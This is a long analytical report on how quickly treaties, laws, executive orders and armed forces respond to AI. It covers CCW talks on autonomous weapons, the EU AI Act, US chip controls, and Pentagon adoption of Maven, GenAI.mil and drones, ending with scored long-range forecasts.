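Countries can also leave treaties quickly. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. The three Baltic states had left by the end of that year. Each needed only its parliament's approval and then had to wait six months.

Neither precedent gives much reason to expect a quick treaty on AI between the United States and China. AI, unlike the blinding laser, is a technology that both countries are already buying and building, and a treaty without them would not be the one forecasters are trying to predict.

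### Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, called on governments to pause development of these weapons. The CCW's members then agreed to discuss the subject and met on 13–16 May 2014. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, describes this as the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons. The members could instead have used the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In the CCW a single country can block a decision, and the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes this as clearly important to the member states.

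UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists what followed. After three informal meetings, the members set up a group of government experts in 2016. By 2019 the group had produced 11 guiding principles. It met for 20 days in 2021 but could not agree on a substantive report. In 2023 it converged on the idea that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which adds little to existing law.

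The listed meetings of the expert group add up to 62 days between 2017 and 2023, or fewer than nine a year. But more meeting time would probably not have been enough. In 2017, 122 states took about four and a half weeks of meetings to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was possible because no state with nuclear weapons took part. The expert group has met for much longer, but has had to satisfy states that want to build autonomous weapons.

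António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules for AI weapons. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A committee chairman proposed 30 days and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

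The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol, but by Friday night the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The text delegates were considering at about 2 a.m. on Saturday still contained "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news reports describe the same outcome.

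The 128 member states gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia's position was a further obstacle, because its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind, and another month of talks would not have changed that.

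If the experts finish on time and all members then accept a binding protocol, they could adopt it in late 2028. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force 33 months after its adoption. At that pace, the new protocol would enter into force in about August 2031, more than 17 years after the first meeting. Supporters could instead move the negotiations out of the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1996. That might produce a treaty by 2028 or 2029, almost certainly without Russia and the United States.

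### Counting efforts that have not finished

The nine-year median leaves out the talks on autonomous weapons and the other efforts without a treaty. The unfinished ones are censored cases, for which only a minimum duration is known, and invented figures show how much they matter. Suppose three efforts to regulate a weapon ended in a treaty after 5, 10 and 15 years, and two others are still going after 12 and 20. The average of the finished efforts is

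(5 + 10 + 15) ÷ 3 = 10 years.

But negotiators have spent 5 + 10 + 15 + 12 + 20 = 62 years on the five efforts and have produced three treaties. The hazard rate is therefore 3 ÷ 62, or about 4.8% a year, and the expected duration is 62 ÷ 3, or about 21 years. The chance that an open effort will succeed within the next three years is

1 − (1 − 3/62)³ ≈ 14%.

A forecaster who used the finished efforts alone would assume 10% a year and get 27%, almost twice as much.

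This calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same every year, but it may fall as talks stall or rise when a government changes. The estimate also rests on only three treaties, so the usual 95% range for the yearly rate is wide, from about 1% to 14%.

Efforts that collapse need different treatment because they will never produce a treaty. Suppose a sixth effort failed for good after 6 years. The record now covers 68 years of effort, with three successes and one collapse. Efforts therefore end at a rate of 4 ÷ 68 a year, and three out of four endings are treaties. The chance of a treaty within three years falls to about 12%. More importantly, the chance of ever getting one is now 75%, whereas the first calculation implied that every effort succeeds if negotiators keep going for long enough.

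Applying the simpler method to the real cases gives a similar result. The seven successful efforts in the table took a total of 73 years from first proposal to signature, or just over 10 years each on average. The talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years, those on other space weapons have lasted 45, and those on the Baruch Plan lasted two before reaching deadlock. That makes 7 treaties in 133 years, or 5.3% a year, which gives a 15% chance of a treaty within three years. Without the space talks, the rate would be 8% a year, the same as the rate implied by the Metaculus forecast that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty.

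The Metaculus volunteers were therefore moderately optimistic by this standard. The real cases are few and hand-picked, and they probably make governments look too fast, because many arms control proposals fail too early for historians to list them. Each case is also timed from a formal proposal or the launch of an organised campaign. Washington and Beijing are not yet discussing a text, so anyone counting from today should expect a longer wait.

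### AI laws

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and the time it took depends on which milestone one chooses.

| Milestone | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | |
| Parliament and national governments agree on its content | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
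| Bans on a few uses apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Most rules for high-risk uses apply | August 2026 in the original law; December 2027 in the Commission's later proposal | 5 years 3 months; 6 years 7 months |

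Companies that put general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards were late. It proposed a longer delay, until August 2028, for AI inside products such as medical devices. The law exempts systems used only for military purposes, so even full enforcement would not restrict an arms race.

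The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. European lawmakers added them during negotiations, and interest grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties on developers applied 2 years and 8 months after that release, compared with 4 years and 3 months after the proposal. Lawmakers could add these duties to a bill that was already moving through Parliament.

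The United States had no comparable federal law by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. All three had reached only proposal, the first milestone on the scale used here. Unfinished bills lapse when the sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, which would be very fast for a law of this size, they would begin around the end of 2028.

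Congress has acted faster on narrower problems. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, became law in May 2025, 11 months after senators first introduced it. Individual states have also been quicker. A California senator introduced SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. But in September 2024 the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator. The effort took almost two years counting from the introduction of that earlier bill, and it produced weaker rules.

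### Orders that took effect within weeks

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Parts of the rule took effect that day and the rest within two weeks. The department used powers that Congress had given it in 2018, and it did not have to ask for public comments first. This is the fastest major government response to AI, counted from publication, but a national commission on AI had recommended stricter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, 19 months before the rule.

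China has also used existing powers quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Seven agencies jointly issued the final version, which they had softened in response to public comments, and it took effect that August, four months after the draft.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The order used emergency production powers to make developers report on their largest models. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. Such a directive shows when officials made a decision, but not whether anyone met the deadline.

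One official can cancel what another has ordered. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The controls of October 2022 survived, but Nvidia soon designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and the department took another year to close the gap. A forecaster predicting that a rule will be in force on a given date therefore has to allow for repeal and evasion as well as delay.

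### One decider or many

These records suggest that one body acting under powers it already has can move in months, while agreement among many takes years. The chip controls are an unusually clean test of this because the subject stays the same while the number of governments changes. The United States acted alone in October 2022, but it also needed the Netherlands and Japan to act, since they make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Those two agreed in principle in January 2023, and both had their own controls in force by September, 11 months after the American ones.

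Other cases fit less well:

| Act | Who had to agree | Clock | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Seven agencies of one government | Draft to entry into force | 4 months |
| Nuclear accident convention | Willing states | Chernobyl accident to entry into force | 6 months |
| New START | United States and Russia | Start of talks to entry into force | 22 months |
| Landmine ban | Willing states | Canadian invitation to entry into force | 2 years 5 months |
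| EU AI Act | European Parliament and most of 27 governments | Proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | United States and Soviet Union | Start of talks to entry into force | 6½ years |
| US workplace safety standards | One agency | Start of work to final rule, on average | More than 7 years |
| Autonomous weapons | 128 states by consensus | First meeting to late 2026 | More than 12 years, unfinished |

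A single decider acts quickly only if the law allows it and its leaders care about the subject. The workplace standards fit the simple explanation worst. The agency that writes them has had the necessary powers since 1970, but in 2012 the GAO found that it had taken more than seven years on average to issue each one. It has to study costs, hold hearings and prepare for lawsuits. The Commerce Department could skip most of this because Congress exempts export controls from the usual procedure.

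The nuclear accident convention is an exception in the opposite direction. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a treaty that requires a country to warn others about a radioactive release. It took effect a month later because only three states had to accept it first. Experts had already written voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. Members also gave up very little, since they agreed to report accidents but kept their reactors.

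Treaties with few parties can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union needed six and a half years for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and talks stopped for more than a year during that time. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, took less than two years, but its negotiators could adapt definitions and inspection routines from an earlier treaty.

Part of the apparent gap also comes from how people choose cases. The fast orders are those that officials issued, and nobody keeps a list of the ones they considered and dropped. Measurement also usually starts later in the process for an order, since a department can discuss it in secret for a year, whereas treaty talks begin in public.

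A better explanation is that delay depends on whether anyone whose consent is necessary would lose something by agreeing. This accounts for the quick accident convention, the long missile talks, and the failure of the autonomous weapons talks to produce a treaty despite majority support. Procedure adds a separate delay, as it did for the workplace standards. Unilateral restrictions on chips or models could therefore come within months of a decision in Washington or Beijing, and there are good precedents for expecting quick regulation in that form. A binding treaty between the two countries would be much more like the missile talks, because each would have to give up something it values and check that the other had done the same.

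In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China have an AI treaty seven months after their first talks fail. The nearest precedent is the nuclear test ban of 1963, which American, British and Soviet negotiators completed in Moscow in less than two weeks, after almost five years of earlier talks. They finished so quickly by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to inspect. An AI treaty could be equally quick if it left out whatever the two countries could not check, but that might include much of the training and use of AI inside each other's data centres.

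## Observations of armed forces adopting AI, 2017 to 2026

Armed forces have used modern AI for almost ten years, so forecasters no longer have to rely only on historical cases such as battleships and treaties. The American record is the most detailed. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that new models be deployed within 30 days of release. He wanted the military to become "AI-first", which he wrote would require reinventing how it operates, not just adding AI to existing work. The Pentagon has made much faster progress in adding AI than in reinventing how it operates.

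### Eight barriers

A former Army aviation officer has written the fullest account of what slows the Pentagon down. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He uses autonomous drones as his case study and sorts the obstacles into eight groups:

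| Barrier | One of his examples | What he expects in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power for the best models | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Helicopter units treated drones as accessories | Leaders resist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone and another its munition | Officials drop many steps quickly |
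| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Resistance is among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing parts and high wages remain |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy could not use it in operations until 2019 | Testing speeds up, with some minimum standard |
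| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain put off an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Still very complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but people still approve the use of force |

Only some of these are bureaucratic inertia. Culture and bureaucratic process are the clearest cases, and Steckler expects a major war to weaken both.

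Ukraine is Steckler's best evidence for that claim. Before 2022 it needed one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. Senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted cheap drones that a pilot steers through a video link, but accepted them because the alternative was losing more territory. Other changes stayed slow even in wartime. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters, the first ones arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently. Steckler's forecast for a war between the United States and China is still untested, because the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 did not threaten the survival of the United States.

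His method is good for finding out how a delay happened, but it can't measure how common such delays are or how many months each barrier adds. He also acknowledges that the eight groups overlap. He says autonomous drones are among the hardest kinds of military AI to adopt, so a forecaster should expect shorter delays for software.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. By December, about eight months later, American forces were using the first version of the project's software against Islamic State. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over most of the work.

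Most users now know Maven as the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, it shows video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on one map. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. More than 20,000 people used the system in May 2025. By September 2026 more than 100,000 did, as Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported. If both figures count the same thing, the number of users doubled about every

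16 months ÷ log₂(5) ≈ 6.9 months.

Many of these people may use Maven only occasionally. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had about 13,000 Maven accounts but about 2,500 regular users (Breaking Defense, 2024). At that ratio, 100,000 accounts would mean about 19,000 regular users. The military has also replaced older software with Maven, which is better evidence of adoption than the number of accounts. The Pentagon's AI chief put the number of replaced systems at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

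Even so, Maven took nine years to spread this far. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, meaning a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands only in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). American forces had used Maven in several conflicts before it became a program of record, which reverses the usual order, so a cycle time measured from March 2026 would be negative.

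### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The most quoted figures about Maven are for how many targets the military can process in a day: fewer than 100 before Maven, 1,000 with software that recognizes objects in images, and 5,000 with the addition of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Steckler attributes the figures to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven. CSIS traces the fivefold gain from language models to an anonymous official of that agency, whom the journalist Katrina Manson quotes in her book *Project Maven*. The evidence for that gain therefore comes from one unnamed official, whose agency has a stake in the system.

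An Army exercise is better evidence of a large gain. In 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 people.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. They struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about

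13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 a day,

which is only 7% of the 5,000 that the software could supposedly process. Something else must have limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time needed for approval, or the number of targets worth hitting. Speeding up one step of a process stops helping once another step is slower.

Heavy bombing isn't new either. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than 40,000 attack sorties in 43 days, or over 900 a day. Sorties and targets are different units, but given that pace, it is hard to treat the number of strikes in 2026 as a new way of fighting. In Iran, commanders still chose targets from intelligence, had people approve them, and sent aircraft and missiles to hit them. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without changing the nature of how America fights or bringing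 strategic success. A new way of fighting might involve the Army permanently cutting its targeting staffs to 20 people, or letting small units order strikes that a headquarters now controls.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Steckler writes that it killed over 175 children and teachers. According to an NPR introduction copied by Stealth Edit Watch, more than 165 died, and military investigators blamed outdated intelligence in their preliminary findings. Nobody had confirmed that AI contributed, according to the same introduction, and the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven played any part.

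### Chatbots for three million people

General AI tools spread through the Pentagon far faster than Maven did. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. By early July 2026, seven months later, almost 1.7 million of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used it (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

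The later figures conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 22 September a senior official, James Mazol, again put the total at 1.7 million users, about 500,000 of whom used generative AI almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official. The site can't have had more users in one week than in total, so one of these figures must be out of date or count something else. The 500,000 frequent users, about 17% of personnel, are a better measure of how far the tools have become part of people's work.

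Most of the delay came before GenAI.mil opened, three years after the release of ChatGPT. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department, less than 3% of personnel, used generative AI, and they mostly relied on the military's own models. The launch of GenAI.mil removed several obstacles by giving staff finished products to use on computers they already had, while their leaders urged them to try.

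The tools also required little change. Staff use them for office tasks such as drafting reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Adoption-capacity theory predicts that a cheap tool that fits existing jobs will spread quickly. The platform has spread much more slowly to secret work. In September 2026, Mazol still described its extension to secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

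Adding a new supplier took longer than the 30-day order would suggest. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the platform in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived almost two months late, on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Computing power may be the next limit. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told the September conference that "we don't have the capacity" to put AI into everything.

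### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon's classified networks depended on one company, Anthropic, for advanced language models. Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on those networks, and Maven's language features ran on Claude. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use.

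Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. On 3 March, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. At the time, American forces were reportedly using Claude in the war through Maven.

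The government made its decision within days but could not replace the product as quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he couldn't just switch on other models, because connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, then agreed to supply classified networks. The dispute should leave the Pentagon with more suppliers, but in the short term it took up time and effort that could have gone into using AI more widely.

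Two courts later reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

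The episode offers evidence both for and against the forecast that a government will take over AI companies' work. The Pentagon punished a leading developer very quickly, under a law that Congress had passed in 2018. But Hegseth did not get the terms he wanted, and his forces lost a supplier during a war.

### AI's share of the budget

Scharre's estimate that AI makes up about 1% of American defence spending is still reasonable, but the share depends on what one counts. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones. That was about 1.3% of a total of roughly $1 trillion. The request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related program called the Joint Fires Network, and $4.2 billion for computing infrastructure. Together they make up

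(2.3 + 4.2) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 0.4%

of the $1.5 trillion requested. These are only two of the Pentagon's AI projects, and Congress had not approved the infrastructure money when Steckler wrote in August.

AI's small share of the defense budget is weaker evidence of inertia than a similar share for submarines or missiles would be. AI companies pay to develop the models and sell them to many customers, so a chatbot for three million people can cost the Pentagon less than a few warships. The budget is a better guide to large physical projects, and in 2026 it contained nothing close to the trillions of dollars for chips and electricity in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

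### Replicator and LUCAS

The Pentagon's recent drone programmes are a better test of how quickly it can field new hardware. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, which was supposed to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), but several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) the same rough figure, and Responsible Statecraft attributes it to the Congressional Research Service.

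LUCAS, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, is the Pentagon's favourite recent example of moving quickly. SpektreWorks, a very small company, won the contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat against Iran less than a year later.

| | Replicator | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | No new budget line; about $500 million a year from existing accounts and later budgets | One $30 million contract through a programme for buying new technology quickly |
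| Contracting | A committee of the armed services chose the systems and used existing contracts | A single company made one product |
| Design | Mostly Switchblade drones, at roughly $100,000 each | A copy of Iran's Shahed drone |
| First units in the field | About nine months after the announcement | Within months of the contract |
| Outcome | Hundreds by the deadline | In combat in under a year |

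In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, blame much of Replicator's trouble on Congress. They explain that Senate appropriators insisted on the normal budget process, which then broke down. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The stopgap laws that replaced it largely keep spending in the previous year's accounts, so the Pentagon had to move money from other programmes, partly with Congress's permission.

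Two officials who worked on Replicator, and so have an interest in this account, described a related problem to Steckler. They said that because the armed services supplied the money, the services also controlled the choices and the contracts. Hicks had presented the lack of a separate budget as a way to avoid new bureaucracy, but it left the services' existing bureaucracy in control.

Hicks approved the first Replicator systems in December 2023, about four months after the announcement, in a process that usually takes one to two years. The first deliveries followed in May 2024. Steckler attributes the later shortfall partly to weak manufacturing and the choice of an expensive drone. Money alone doesn't explain it, since $1 billion over two years would in principle buy 10,000 drones at $100,000 each. According to Aviation Today (2025), Replicator's former director told a panel that the Pentagon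 had put thousands more drones on contract by the time he left, and he considered the mission accomplished. Replicator may have reached its goal if contracts are counted, but Hicks had promised deliveries.

LUCAS had advantages that a truly new weapon would lack. Iranian engineers had already worked out the basic design, and Russia had proved it in Ukraine since the autumn of 2022. Counted from then, the American response took about three and a half years. Nor did LUCAS have to meet Replicator's target. At a commonly reported price of $35,000 each, $30 million would buy about

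30,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 860 drones,

even if all the money went on drones. On this contract alone, LUCAS would also be a programme that delivered hundreds. Its success is good evidence that the Pentagon can field an existing design within months, but it is not yet evidence that it can do so in large numbers.

### Helicopters and the wrong drone

Money and contracts can't explain what happened to the Army's Shadow drone. In 2006, the Army paired various drones with Apache attack helicopters in Iraq. The colonel in command said the share of successful missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force that achieved this experimented constantly and changed its equipment as it learned.

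In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command, partly because it was retiring its scout helicopters. It chose the Shadow because the drone was familiar and could already work with the Apache. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Infantry units had found it useful for watching an area, but a former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some of these units left their Shadows at home when they deployed.

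The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Officers earned credit for persisting with it, and junior leaders had few ways to report that the drone didn't help. Steckler's account is detailed but also personal, because he served in one of the units concerned.

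In this case, the Army adopted a drone early, fitted it into a way of fighting built around helicopter pilots, and then could not give it up. Both fitting the drone to existing practice and holding on to it are consistent with Allison's theory. A forecaster who counted drones or official announcements would have seen rapid adoption from 2014 onwards.

### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has changed its way of fighting much faster. It uses about 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion, it made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. That fits Posen's view that a serious threat can change doctrine within a few years. The new branch may also give drone officers the career path that Rosen considered necessary.

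Cheap drones and the threat of defeat changed how Ukraine fights, and AI played a smaller part by then making the drones work better. Ukrainian companies sell modules for about $300 that keep a drone flying towards a target after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. According to an earlier CSIS report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Ukraine would then need about 1.3 drones for each one that reaches its target, instead of five to ten. But every system still needs at least one human pilot, and the chief executive of a Ukrainian company that makes such modules said in January 2026 that claims about swarms were "overstated".

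Evidence about China is thinner because its armed forces don't publish user numbers or let outside auditors examine their programmes. Researchers rely on procurement notices instead. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.9% of China's official defence budget of roughly $178 billion, similar to the American share. Both figures are uncertain, since the AI estimate lacks secret contracts and the official budget leaves out some military spending.

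Chinese firms can also add a new model to a product quickly. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. However, a presentation comes before fielding and, like a Pentagon demonstration, does not prove that an army has changed.

Chinese officers and defence researchers describe many of the difficulties that Steckler found in the United States. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 59 of their journal articles and found worries about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. Authors who want more funding have reason to stress problems, and published articles may leave out secret progress. Still, the articles give little support to the idea that an authoritarian government can get its forces to absorb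 AI just by ordering them to.

Chinese companies hold over 80% of the world drone market, so China could probably expand production faster than the United States. But China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had no recent chance to learn in combat which uses of AI work, whereas Ukraine's forces have that chance every day.

### Which milestone software has changed

The cases with usable dates give different answers for different milestones:

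| Case | First use | Wide use | Changed way of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, United States | 8 months after the project began | About 9 years after it began | Not by late 2026 |
| General chatbots, United States | Pentagon-wide launch 3 years after ChatGPT | 7 months after the launch | Not by late 2026 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine | Early in the 2022 invasion | Within about 2 years | Within about 2 years |

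Software is reaching its first military users faster than earlier technologies did, and tools that fit existing jobs are also becoming widespread faster. Large American weapons typically take eight to twelve years to reach their first units, but GenAI.mil reached more than half of the Pentagon's personnel in seven months. The difference is smaller for Maven, which took about nine years to spread widely, compared with about fifteen for radio in the US Navy. Much of Maven's nine years passed before language models became good enough to help, so a new tool on the same platform might spread faster.

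The American evidence doesn't yet show whether doctrine now changes faster than it did with earlier technologies. Maven had not changed doctrine after nine years, but the case is censored, and submarines, radio and carriers needed 13 to 20 years. American forces could change how they fight in 2030 and still be faster than any of those precedents. Ukraine made such a change in about two years, but with cheap hardware, human pilots and an invading army on its territory.

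Who gets promoted is one early sign of whether AI will change how an army fights. The Army has created career paths for AI officers and robotics technicians, which Rosen would regard as a necessary first step. Steckler expects the AI path to produce too few officers because it requires graduate-level training. The Army doesn't plan to assign the technicians to units smaller than a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers. If these specialists remain technical advisers and never reach senior command, the Army could have excellent software in every headquarters and still fight much as it did before.

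## Scores of past forecasts, and a worked forecast

Hardly anyone publishes dated forecasts of promotions, doctrine or other slow changes inside armed forces, so researchers have few to score. The longest scored record covers older forecasts about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about nuclear weapons from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would declare itself one within 5, 10 and 25 years, after at least one verifiable test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Both sets of questions were small additions to a larger study of political judgement. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024)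 scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

The scoring rule was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
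|---|---|---|
| How often the change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Score for always giving the true rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists' score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists' score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average forecast minus true rate | +6 points | −3 points |

Nobody could have known the true rates in advance, so beating them was an achievement. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

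The last row matters most for the charge of bias. If forecasters generally neglected inertia, they should have expected too much change on both subjects. They expected too much change in nuclear weapons, the closer parallel to military AI, but too little in borders. The nuclear result is also fragile, because it depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. If Iran had tested a bomb before 2013, the true rate would have been 7 in 42, or 17%, and most of the error would have disappeared.

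The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. Their scale had no step between zero and 10%, and they chose zero 65% of the time. A follow-up analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that the specialists' 25-year forecasts separated future nuclear powers from other countries almost perfectly. It suggests that the questions were fairly easy, the forecasters were unusually good, or both.

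Another result from the same study points away from the sceptic's charge. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 41%.

Most people whose first answer was 10% or more raised their later answers by less than this formula requires. Someone who does this would underestimate government action over long periods, even if their five-year forecast were perfect.

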